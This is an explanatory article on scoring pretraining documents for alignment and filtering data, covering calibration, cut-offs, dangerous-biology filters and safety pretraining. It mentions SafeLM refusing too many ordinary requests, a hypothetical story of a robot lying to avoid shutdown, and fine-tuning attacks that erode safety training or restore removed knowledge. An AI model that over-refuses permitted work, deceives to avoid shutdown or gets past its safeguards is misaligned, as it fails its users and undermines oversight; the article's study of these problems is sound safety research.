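# How the intended use of a document score should shape its definition of alignment

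## What a document score is and the three uses made of it

A large language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text, the corpus, through the model and adjusts the model to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. Training on conversations and rules of conduct comes afterwards, in post-training, and for years developers tried to give a model its values almost entirely at that stage. But pretraining teaches by imitation, and some of the text on the internet sets a bad example. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private data and buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate. Pretraining also uses most of the computing and data, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, argue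 that tendencies a model picks up there may be hard to overwrite later.

Some developers score each document in the corpus for how well it fits the values they want the model to have. They then leave out the bad documents, give the good ones more weight, or keep everything and tag text as good or bad. "Aligned" here describes a text rather than a model, and somebody has to write down what it means. One written definition may not serve all three uses.

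### How a corpus gets its scores

A pretraining corpus is too large for anyone to read. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) put modern pretraining datasets at hundreds of millions of documents or more. A person reading one document a minute without stopping would need about 950 years to read 500 million of them. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion web documents by machine.

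Using a strong language model to label every document in a large corpus is expensive. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) estimated that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a popular web corpus, would cost about 46 million US dollars at the prices of Google's Gemini Flash model. The usual workaround is to have the strong model label a sample, then train a cheaper model to copy it.

FineWeb-Edu came out of this recipe, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes in detail. Its developers first wrote a rubric, the instructions for scoring, that rated educational value from 0 to 5 by adding points criterion by criterion. They focused it on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that dense research abstracts would not always score highest. An LLM judge (a language model prompted with the rubric, in this case Llama-3-70B-Instruct) then scored 460,000 web pages. The developers trained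 a small regression model on 410,000 of those scores and kept the other 50,000 for checking. This model sits on top of an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The regression model then scored all 15 trillion tokens of the parent corpus in 6,000 GPU-hours. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) follows nearly the same steps for German, with 500,000 judged documents and a separate small model for each of coherence, information value and educational quality.

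Safety scores are produced the same way. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained small classifiers on a judge's safety labels and released one of them. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, later ran it over about 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computation another way, by first screening documents with a list of suspicious keywords, so that more than 91% of pretraining documents never reached the classifier.

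A small classifier trained to copy a judge's scores also copies its mistakes, and the judge is at best a stand-in for a careful reader using the rubric. When Maini and colleagues tested several possible judges, one of the Llama models gave an article about home-made robotic sunglasses a danger score of 4 out of 5, citing "potential radiation exposure", although the radiation was sunlight.

### What the rubric covers, what the number means, where the line falls

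A developer who says that documents "below 3 are misaligned" has made three decisions at once, and could have changed any one of them without changing the other two.

One is what the rubric counts as aligned. The safety rubric in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) covers things such as inappropriate language, adult themes, extremist beliefs and instructions for illegal acts. Tice and colleagues are concerned instead with how a text depicts the behaviour of AI systems. A short story in which a courteous robot lies to its operators to avoid being switched off, with no swearing or gore, would pass a rubric for offensive content, but a rubric for AI conduct might rate it among the worst documents in the corpus. Changing the scale or the cut-off will not reconcile the two rubrics.

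Scores also differ in what their numbers mean. On a severity scale like the one in *Follow the Gradient*, a 5 is worse than a 3, while in FineWeb-Edu higher numbers are better, so it is easy to misread one as the other. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues trained gives a probability instead. A document at 0.9 is more likely to be about the unwanted topic than one at 0.6, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a common method in which a classifier learns to tell a small prized collection from the bulk of the web, so its score measures resemblance to that collection. The paper reasonably asks whether such a score matches anyone's intuitive idea of quality.

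A score can also be only a rank. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorted the documents in its corpus into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers by percentile. The top tiers of "Adult Content" and "Science and Technology" therefore have the same tier number, though their documents may not be equally good.

The choice of cut-off depends on its consequences. FineWeb-Edu's developers tried several cut-offs and chose 3 because models trained on the remaining text gave the best trade-off between benchmarks. Minder and colleagues also used a cut-off of 3, but on a scale of harm, so it is unrelated to FineWeb-Edu's.

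### Measuring how good a score is

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents and 10,000 of them are bad. The base rate, the share of all documents that are bad, is 1%. A classifier flags 20,000 documents, of which 8,000 are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are bad, is 8,000 out of 20,000, or 40%. Its recall, the share of bad documents that it flags, is 8,000 out of 10,000, or 80%. The 980,000 unflagged documents still include the 2,000 bad ones it missed, a contamination rate of about 0.2%.

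Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same classifier runs on a cleaner corpus, with only 1,000 bad documents in a million, it still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags about 1.2% of the good ones. That produces 800 correct flags and about 12,100 false ones, so precision drops to about 6%.

The classifier that Minder and colleagues used scored 4.7% of documents at 3 or above. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-score 975 of the documents that the classifier had scored at the very top of the scale. It rated 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and internet address records. The 4.7% is therefore the share flagged, and the base rate could be quite different. Recall is also unknown, because the audit covered only flagged documents.

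Moving the cut-off trades precision against recall. In *DETER* (2026), which concerns keeping medical text out of training, one setting of the classifier catches 99% of medical documents at a precision of 0.45. The setting with the best F1 (a standard average of precision and recall) would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus. F1 is also calculated against reference labels, which for FineWeb-Edu came from the judge, Llama. The F1 of 82% for FineWeb-Edu's small model therefore measures how closely its labels match Llama's, which is not quite the same as how well it recognises educational pages.

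Precision also depends on whether it is measured over the documents kept or the documents removed. Li and colleagues wanted a corpus with nothing harder than elementary-school text, and they call their filter precision-first. On a test set of graded school readings, it kept about 35% of the suitable passages and none of the advanced ones, so its precision for the documents kept is high. Measured by what it removed, the same filter has perfect recall for advanced passages on that test, but it also removed about 65% of the suitable ones.

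Calibration means that the score agrees with the truth at every point on its scale. If 100 documents each have a score of 0.8 for "probability of being good", about 80 should be good. On a scale of degree, documents scored 4 should average 4 when careful readers apply the same rubric. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that human annotators using FineWeb-Edu's rubric scored pages 0.77 points lower on average than the LLM judge did. These pages were not typical, because the researchers chose those whose classifier score changed most when rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. Still, a gap of that size would move many documents across a cut-off of 3.

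Ranking quality ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. One way to measure it is to take every pair of documents and count how often the better one has the higher score. Four documents make six pairs, so a score that swaps two neighbours gets five of six right, or 0.83. A score can have perfect ranking and poor calibration, as in this invented case, where score B is simply score A squared:

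| Document | True degree of fit | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Both scores order all six pairs correctly, but every number in the last column is too low. This doesn't affect a developer who wants to keep the better half, because a cut-off of 0.5 on A and one of 0.3 on B keep the same two documents. It matters a lot to a developer who wants each document to count in proportion to its score, because document 4 outweighs document 1 by four to one under A and by sixteen to one under B. Conversely, a score of 0.5 for all four documents would match their average and so be calibrated, but it would be useless for choosing between them.

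The two properties can be repaired separately. *FlexGuard* (2026), a moderation system, adjusts a judge's 0–100 risk scores to agree with trusted safe-or-unsafe labels while keeping the scores in the same order. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem. Its judge's scores bunched together on heavily curated data, so the judge instead chose the more useful of two documents. Each document went through seven such comparisons, and its score was computed from the results.

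### One notation for removal, upweighting and tagging

The score of document x is s(x), where higher is better, and the loss L(x) measures how badly the model predicts x. Ordinary pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the sum of L(x) over the corpus. Korbak and colleagues wrote filtering, weighting and tagging as variations on this objective. A slightly simplified version of their scheme, which covers all three uses, gives each document a weight w and trains the model to minimise the sum of w times L(x).

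| Use | Weight of document x | Text the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1 if s(x) ≥ t, otherwise 0 | x |
| Upweighting | w(s(x)), which rises with the score | x |
| Tagging | 1 for every document | the pair (tag, x) |

In removal, t is the cut-off. Minder and colleagues applied the zero literally in their filtered comparison model by leaving the harmful documents in the training stream and switching off the loss on them. More often, developers drop the documents and fill the gap with further passes over the rest, as Korbak and colleagues did. If a fifth of the text is dropped and the training budget stays the same, the remaining documents count 1.25 times on average, a side effect the table does not show.

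Upweighting can mean repeating a document or multiplying its loss. Korbak and colleagues include a version with the weight exp(s(x)/β), where a smaller β makes the weight rise more steeply with the score. An error that adds the same constant to every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it leaves the relative weights of documents unchanged, but an error that stretches the scores changes them.

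With tagging, the model is trained on every document at full weight, and a control tag in front of the text marks it as good or bad. Here the cut-off t determines which tag a document gets. When using the model, the developer supplies the good tag and the model continues from it. There can be more than two tags, and Cui and colleagues used five labels running from low to high.

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a robotics study, uses one family of quality scores in all three ways. Its "documents" are recordings of people steering a robot arm. The researchers either kept the top half, weighted the loss with a capped exponential, or attached a quality tag from 1 to 5. When they weighted whole recordings rather than short stretches, they took the weight from the recording's percentile rank, so only the order of the scores affected training.

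### A starting rule

The notation suggests that each use needs something different from the score. Removal needs precision at the bottom of the scale, because it acts only on the documents there and they should all be bad. Upweighting needs calibration across the whole range, because the size of every score affects training. Tagging needs accurate labels on bad text, because the model learns what the bad tag means from the documents that carry it. If this is right, a developer should define "aligned" differently for each use. The definition for removal should be narrow and strict about the worst cases, the one for upweighting should be finely graded, and the one for tagging should be careful about what makes a text bad.

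This is a guess based on the algebra, and parts of it already look doubtful. The removal clause does not mention recall, but O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much to miss less, and the cut-off in *DETER* serves the same aim. The upweighting clause requires calibration, but weights taken from percentile ranks, like those of Yan and colleagues, only require the scores to be in the right order.

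Some arithmetic supports the tagging clause. In the corpus of a million documents above, 0.2% of the documents tagged good would be bad, while 60% of those tagged bad would be good. Whether tagging those good documents as bad does more damage than tagging 2,000 bad documents as good depends on what a model learns from each kind of mistake, which only training runs can show.

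## Removing documents to keep knowledge out: where to cut and which error costs more

A developer may remove documents so that a model never learns a subject, such as how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Removing toxic or harmful-sounding text in the hope of a better-behaved model is a separate job with different results. Simple arithmetic shows that precision, which the starting rule prescribes here, is mostly the wrong goal for dangerous knowledge.

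### Deriving the cut-off

Take a document whose score implies a probability p that it is bad. Let H be the harm from keeping a bad document, and V the value lost by removing a good one. Keeping this document costs pH on average, and removing it costs (1 − p)V. Removal is cheaper when pH is larger than (1 − p)V, which rearranges to:

p > V / (V + H)

If H and V are equal, the cut-off is 50%. If H is 50 times V, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. In that case, a developer should remove a document that has a 3% chance of being bad, even though 97 out of 100 such documents are fine.

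Because the formula compares p with a single cut-off, the score only has to place each document on the correct side of it. With a cut-off of 2%, a document should be removed whether its true chance of being bad is 60% or 95%, but the difference between 1% and 4% changes the decision. Removal therefore needs calibration only near the cut-off.

Classifier scores are often far from the true probabilities in that region because bad documents are much more common in the training set than in the corpus. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of good and bad documents, then runs it on a corpus where 0.5% are bad. If good and bad documents look the same in both places, a document that scores 0.5 has about a 0.5% chance of being bad in the corpus, rather than the even odds it had in the training set. A 2% chance corresponds to a score of about 0.8. A developer who set the cut-off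 at 0.02 would throw away documents with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being bad.

V depends on what replaces the removed document. It is close to zero if the replacement is equally useful, and large if the removed documents were the only good ones on their subject.

### Two filters on a million documents

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, 5,000 of them bad, and a developer can choose between a loose filter and a strict one. The false-positive rate is the share of good documents that a filter removes.

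| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Bad documents removed | 4,750 | 3,500 |
| Good documents removed | 19,900 | 995 |
| Precision | 19% | 78% |
| Bad documents left in | 250 | 1,500 |
| Total cost if H = 50V | 32,400V | 75,995V |
| Total cost if H = 10V | 22,400V | 15,995V |

The loose filter leaves a sixth as many bad documents in the corpus as the strict filter does, but it removes 18,905 more good ones, which is under 2% of the good text. Its precision is far lower, as four out of five documents it removes are harmless. The two filters result in the same total loss when H is about 15 times V.

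A developer worried about bioweapons will set H far above that and choose the loose filter. A developer who is removing dull or clumsy pages should choose the strict one, since missing a dull page does very little damage.

*DETER*, the study on keeping medical text out of training, applies two cut-offs to one score. Both use the same definition of "medical", but a flag has different consequences. The first cut-off, which the researchers set for recall, removes a fifth of the corpus. The second selects the highest-scoring part of the removed documents, about 5% of the corpus, as negative examples. At regular intervals during pretraining, the model takes a training step that makes it worse at predicting them. A good document among these would train the model against something useful, so the researchers set this cut-off for precision. It reaches a precision of 0.94, with a recall of only 0.51.

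### Keeping dangerous biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues, who over-filtered on purpose, targeted biology that might help someone build a biological weapon. They measured knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test about facts that are harmless but close to dangerous ones. To build the filter, they had the language model Llama 3.3 70B extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on such topics. The final list had 6,178 terms, such as "phlebovirus" and "viral assembly", and the filter flagged any document with two or more of them.

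The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus and 9.36% of those in the smaller, richer mix that the model is trained on last. The strong version of the filter removed all of them. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final mix to a classifier, which cleared about half, so only 4.96% of the mix was removed. The classifier's cut-off was a score of 0.0105. This score can't be read as a true probability, because a third of the classifier's training documents were bad, far more than in any web corpus. If it could, the cut-off would imply that H is about 94 times V.

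The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio questions that other models could not guess from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered ones got 34% to 35%, while random guessing would get 25%. Filtering barely changed scores on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who can download the model could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, meaning training the model further on text of their choice. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. That is more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Filtering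 does not help when the prompt contains the dangerous passage, because the model can answer from it.

Filtering with the keyword list alone, without the classifier to rescue good documents, removed more than necessary but lowered the average on general benchmarks by less than one percentage point. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar result from the AI company Anthropic. When they removed text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to chance, fell by a third, while the model kept its useful abilities. Tice and colleagues also prioritized recall when they removed text about AI systems. Their keyword filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and they doubt that such a blunt filter would suit a production model.

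O'Brien and colleagues report that the biology keyword list had a precision of 58% on one test set and 44% on another, with recall of about 98% on both. Neither precision applies to the corpus. About 43% of the documents in the first set and 36% in the second were bad, meaning they covered dual-use biology, and many of the good documents were biology papers, which are the hardest to distinguish from bad ones. On the second set, the list flagged roughly 69% of the good documents, but it flagged only 8.42% of all documents in the corpus. For precision on the corpus to be 44%, about 3.7% of all the web documents would have to cover dual-use biology, which seems far too many. If the true share were 0.5%, precision would be about 6%.

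The second test set added 7,664 web documents to the research papers, but the researchers had drawn all 7,664 from documents that the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. Its 98% recall therefore measures how well it catches research papers and machine-written versions of them, such as lectures, exams and articles. Its recall on ordinary web pages could be lower, though the filtered models' poor scores on WMDP-Bio suggest that the list missed little.

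### Why the last few bad documents matter most

Several experiments suggest that the harm done by each missed document depends on how many are missed. The cut-off formula treats H as a constant, so it counts the tenth missed document as just as harmful as the thousandth.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld single skills from models and measured how far behind they fell. Their cleanest case is chess, where the skill is getting a king out of check. They kept a fraction f of the training examples for that skill and left everything else alone. The odds that the model picks a legal escape, compared with a model that saw all the examples, were then multiplied by:

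(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

τ measures how much the rest of the corpus teaches the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. If τ is large, withholding the examples achieves little. Marosi and Antal estimated τ from a model trained without the examples, and the formula then very closely predicted the results for 15 models trained on only some of them. They also found that τ shrinks as a model improves, from about 0.15 early on to about 0.014.

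The strict filter on the million documents leaves 30% of the bad ones, and the loose filter leaves 5%. Putting those shares into the formula gives:

| Share of bad documents left | Odds of success, weaker model (τ = 0.15) | Odds of success, stronger model (τ = 0.014) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% (strict filter) | 39% | 31% |
| 5% (loose filter) | 17% | 6% |
| 0% | 13% | 1.4% |

In the stronger model, removing the first 3,500 bad documents divides the odds by about three, removing the next 1,250 divides them by about five, and removing the last 250 divides them by a further four to five. On average, removing one of the last 250 documents reduces the odds by a far larger percentage than removing one of the first 3,500.

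This table is only a rough guide, because chess differs from virology. With no fitted parameters, the formula also worked for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model, but its errors were larger on most other skills. Removing whole chess games had a slightly weaker effect than removing individual examples. The share left equals one minus the recall only when bad documents are rare. About 94% of chess games contain a check, so a filter that catches 90% of those games still leaves about 66% of the check positions after the corpus is refilled from the same source.

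The general shape does turn up elsewhere. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, took a good classifier for medical text and flipped some of its labels at random. The first few errors did the most damage to the filter, and the damage levelled off as errors piled up. (Random flipping adds false alarms as well as misses, so this isn't a pure test of recall.)

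This is a reason for a developer who can already catch most of the bad documents to set the cut-off even lower than the simple formula suggests. A developer stuck at 50% recall is in a worse position, because catching a few per cent more will have little noticeable effect.

### Removing tokens instead of documents

Wherever the cut-off is set, a document score can't separate a few unwanted words from the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford print a training example from an article about growing vegetables in water that mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in passing. Most people would call that a farming article, and a document filter would rightly keep it, but its few words of medicine would stay too, and such mentions add up across a web corpus.

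Rathi and Radford therefore scored every token. As *DETER* later did, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted to keep knowledge of biology intact. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal from predicting them. In another, a placeholder replaces each medical token. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared token removal with document removal at many cut-offs. When both methods did the same damage to medical knowledge, token removal did less damage to knowledge of biology.

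They measure a filter's strength as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model's loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document removal and more than 7,000 times with token removal using the placeholder. Both figures grew with model size.

These comparisons used the cut-offs with the best F1. In a separate experiment on models of up to 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they removed. At large enough sizes, aggressive cuts came closer to the ideal of a model that is bad at medicine and good at everything else. Their explanation is that an aggressive cut removes nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, and a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains. So a poor classifier can still make a good filter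 if the developer sets it to very high recall and can pay for a bigger model. However, the aggressive filters also made the models worse in general.

A developer with only document scores has another reason to worry about the quality of the judge's labels. When Rathi and Radford trained strong classifiers on labels from deliberately weak ones, the token classifiers outperformed the weak classifiers that labeled their data, but the document classifiers did worse than theirs.

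### A training method that tolerates missed documents

The case for recall depends on missed documents doing their full harm. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a knowledge localization method. When a model is trained this way, missed documents mostly don't do their full harm.

The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on a document labeled bad, only the reserved part changes. On some documents confidently labeled good, the developer switches the reserved part off so that the model learns to work without it. All other documents, including any missed bad ones, train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

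What the network learns from the missed documents still goes mostly into the reserved part, because that part has already started to handle such text. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which parameters unlabelled documents affected most.

Their cleanest test trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They hid a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, among the unlabelled documents. The finished model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leak was less than 1% of the missed text, compared with 100% under plain filtering. The leak stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

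They also simulated classifiers across the full range of recall (the true-positive rate) and false-positive rates. SGTM removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering at almost every setting except perfect recall, and the gap was especially large when recall was between 40% and 80%. It also left the model worse at English over most of that range, most of all when the classifier was good. A developer with an excellent classifier may be better off filtering.

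If a missed document leaks 1% of its contents, then as a rough guess H falls from 50V to 0.5V and the cut-off rises from 2% to 67%, which makes precision worth having again. The preference for recall comes from how ordinary training treats a missed document, and a different training method could reverse it. The evidence so far comes from tiny models, with 64 million and 254 million parameters, and on the larger one SGTM wasted about 5% of the computing spent on general knowledge.

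The same paper has the best evidence on V. Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia with biology as the unwanted subject. They expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty, based on how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to match it. On neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, the penalty was 7% when only the biology articles were removed and 67% when the articles on those subjects were removed as well. SGTM was in between at 38%. On unrelated subjects like history, both filters produced slightly better models, since more of the training budget went to that text. The good documents that a loose filter removes cluster near the banned subject, so the harm from a loose biology filter will fall mostly on the model's knowledge of medicine.

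### What even perfect recall leaves behind

Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurs, then had them rank the legal replies to the first check in new games. These models ranked the human player's move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had seen checks throughout training. The models trained without checks still gave a lot of weight to illegal moves, but much of their skill at answering checks had come from games that any filter for checks would have kept.

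A wider definition might fix this, but a better classifier can't. When Marosi and Antal also withheld positions where a careless move would expose the king, training on the rest of the corpus was about 63% less effective at teaching the skill. Withholding other positions at random made it 19% to 33% less effective.

How long a filter lasts under fine-tuning is less certain. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. In *DETER*, a filtered model of about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Adding the negative examples raised this to 2.09 million, still far below 300 million. One likely reason for the gap is that predicting medical prose in general is much easier than answering expert questions about particular viruses. Another is that 300 million tokens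 may be too short an attack. Marosi and Antal point out that it is 0.055% of the tokens used to pretrain those models.

They ran a longer experiment themselves, on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus that kept only 3% of its documents on the programming language Rust. When they restored the missing documents, the model closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to get that far. Removing documents therefore delays a model's learning of the material, and as models improved, filtering opened a wider gap but relearning took less training.

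The removal clause of the starting rule therefore needs revising. When the aim is to keep knowledge out, the filter should favour recall and accept low precision, at least until the losses in neighbouring subjects become too large. The definition should also change from one that is narrow and strict about the worst cases to one that covers borderline material and is based on what a document teaches, since a textbook chapter on viral genetics teaches more than a thriller about a plague. The rubric for *DETER* similarly lists which topics count as medical and which don't, and instructs the judge to go by a document's subject and ignore its vocabulary.

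### Checking what the filter missed

A developer who relies on recall has to measure it, which requires reading documents the filter kept, not just those it flagged. Reading only the flagged documents, as Minder and colleagues did, is appealing because there are few of them and they include many interesting mistakes.

A sound audit divides the corpus into bands by score, on both sides of the cut-off, and takes a random sample from each. Multiplying the share of bad documents in each sample by the size of its band gives an estimate for the whole corpus. The bands have different jobs:

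- **Well above the cut-off**, a few hundred documents are enough to estimate precision.
- **Around the cut-off**, the sample tests calibration where it counts. If H is 50V, about 2% of these documents should be bad, or 20 in a sample of 1,000. Finding 60 means that the filter should remove more, and finding 2 means that it removes too much. Anything from about 11 to 29 could be luck.
- **Well below the cut-off**, bad documents are so rare that the sample may contain none, and the question becomes how much comfort to take from that.

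If a share q of the documents is bad, the chance of drawing n clean ones in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, so after n clean documents, a developer can be 95% confident that the share of bad ones is below that. If one document in the sample is bad, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The loose filter in the example keeps 975,350 documents. Suppose the developer knows from the other samples that it removed 4,750 bad ones, and now reads documents at random from those it kept:

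| Clean documents read | Upper limit on share bad | Upper limit on missed documents | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 9,750 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 975 | 83% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | about 250 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 98 | 98% |

Even if 300 documents sampled from the filtered corpus are all clean, the filter may have missed two thirds of the bad text. Proving 95% recall takes nearly 12,000 clean documents in a row, and a filter that leaves 250 bad documents in the corpus would pass that test only one time in twenty. To pass reliably, a filter needs recall well above 95%.

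An LLM judge can read 30,000 web pages, which no person will do for this task, and people can then check the pages it flags. That check won't reveal what the judge misses, so the judge's recall needs a separate test on documents that experts already know to be bad.

Even samples of that size are too small for a real corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list left about 375 million pretraining documents unflagged. If a developer checked 30,000 of them and found no misses, the full set could still contain 37,500, which is more than the 24,453 papers in the expert collection that defined the target. A developer can do better by looking where misses are most likely. For a list that flags documents with two or more terms, an obvious place to start is the documents with exactly one.

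## Removing documents to change how a model behaves

A filter for dangerous biology works by leaving the model ignorant of it, but a filter for insults or cruelty can't work quite that way, because a model needs no special knowledge to write cruel text. Every word in "you are worthless and everyone knows it" appears millions of times in harmless text, and a model that has never read the sentence can still write it.

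The model may instead lose the ability to recognise cruelty. Post-training teaches a chatbot to avoid abuse and turn down harmful requests, and both are probably easier to learn for a model that already has some idea of what abuse looks like. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported early signs of this problem. Filtering toxic text out of two corpora made models less likely to write such text, but also worse at identifying it. Filtering for quality made models worse at identifying toxic text and more likely to write it.

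In the cut-off formula for removal, H (the harm from keeping a bad document) is large for a virology protocol. It may be small for a page of insults, and could be negative if the page helps the model learn what to avoid.

### SafeLM's score and what happens at each level

Maini and colleagues compared removal with other treatments while building SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 with both a small classifier and the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, which was given the rubric, and used the higher score. This raises recall, because a bad document is missed only if both scorers miss it, but it also raises false alarms. If each scorer catches 70% of the bad documents and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91% of the bad documents and wrongly flag nearly 10% of the good ones. Both effects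 are probably smaller in practice, since the two scorers follow the same rubric and likely share many mistakes.

The score decides what happens to the document:

- **Score 0:** The document stays as it is.
- **Scores 1 to 3:** A language model rewrites the document to add context and explain the risks. One web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture.
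- **Scores 4 and 5:** A language model turns the document into a dialogue in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. In a further step, it turns these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.

A false alarm in the middle band does little damage because the model still reads a version of the page. At the top of the scale, a false alarm turns a harmless page into an example of an assistant refusing something, which is a bad lesson if the request was fine. This could happen often, since most documents at the top of the released classifier's scale were benign in the audit by Minder and colleagues. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the same classifier on short requests, and it flagged 86% of the unsafe ones and 41% of the safe ones.

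They also found that SafeLM turns down too many requests. It gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 93.7% for a similar model without safety pretraining, and it did about half as well on a test of following instructions exactly. Nobody has traced this to false alarms in the scores, and Maini and colleagues found no such problem on their own set of harmless requests that sound harmful.

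To find out which treatments mattered, Maini and colleagues trained models on five mixes of text and gave them all safety post-training. They then fine-tuned each model on grade-school maths problems and measured its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complied with. Safety post-training had brought this close to zero for their main models, but even harmless fine-tuning can wear that training away. The figures therefore show how much of it survived:

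| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Keeping only the cleanest documents left the model less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. They may be right, but the filter was extremely broad. It removed every document that scored 1 or more, presumably including the page about Duluth. The result is decent evidence against a broad definition of harmful text, but it doesn't test a narrow one, because none of the five mixes removed only documents that scored 4 or 5.

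The last three rows are about adding text, and some of that text was practice in refusing, which is what the test measures. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5.1, although the researchers credit moral education with the largest gain.

### Adding abuse on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding bad text instead of removing it. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They raised the share of 4chan from zero to 25% in steps of five percentage points without reducing the amount of C4, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mix.

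They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Another was steering, which shifts the network's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text while the model writes. They also tried two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic scorer called Perspective rated the output from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic, on two public sets of prompts:

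| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly worse than the model trained without it, but it was better after each of the four treatments. The benefit peaked when 4chan made up about 10% to 15% of the training data and shrank at higher shares.

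The proposed explanation is that a network must represent many concepts in limited space. A concept that is rare in the training data ends up sharing a direction with unrelated ones, so steering against it disturbs them too. In a tiny artificial network, Li, Chen and colleagues showed that giving a rare pattern more training data reduced this overlap. In the real models, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the network's internal activity. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none, but classifiers were very accurate on more parts of the network, and steering acts on those parts.

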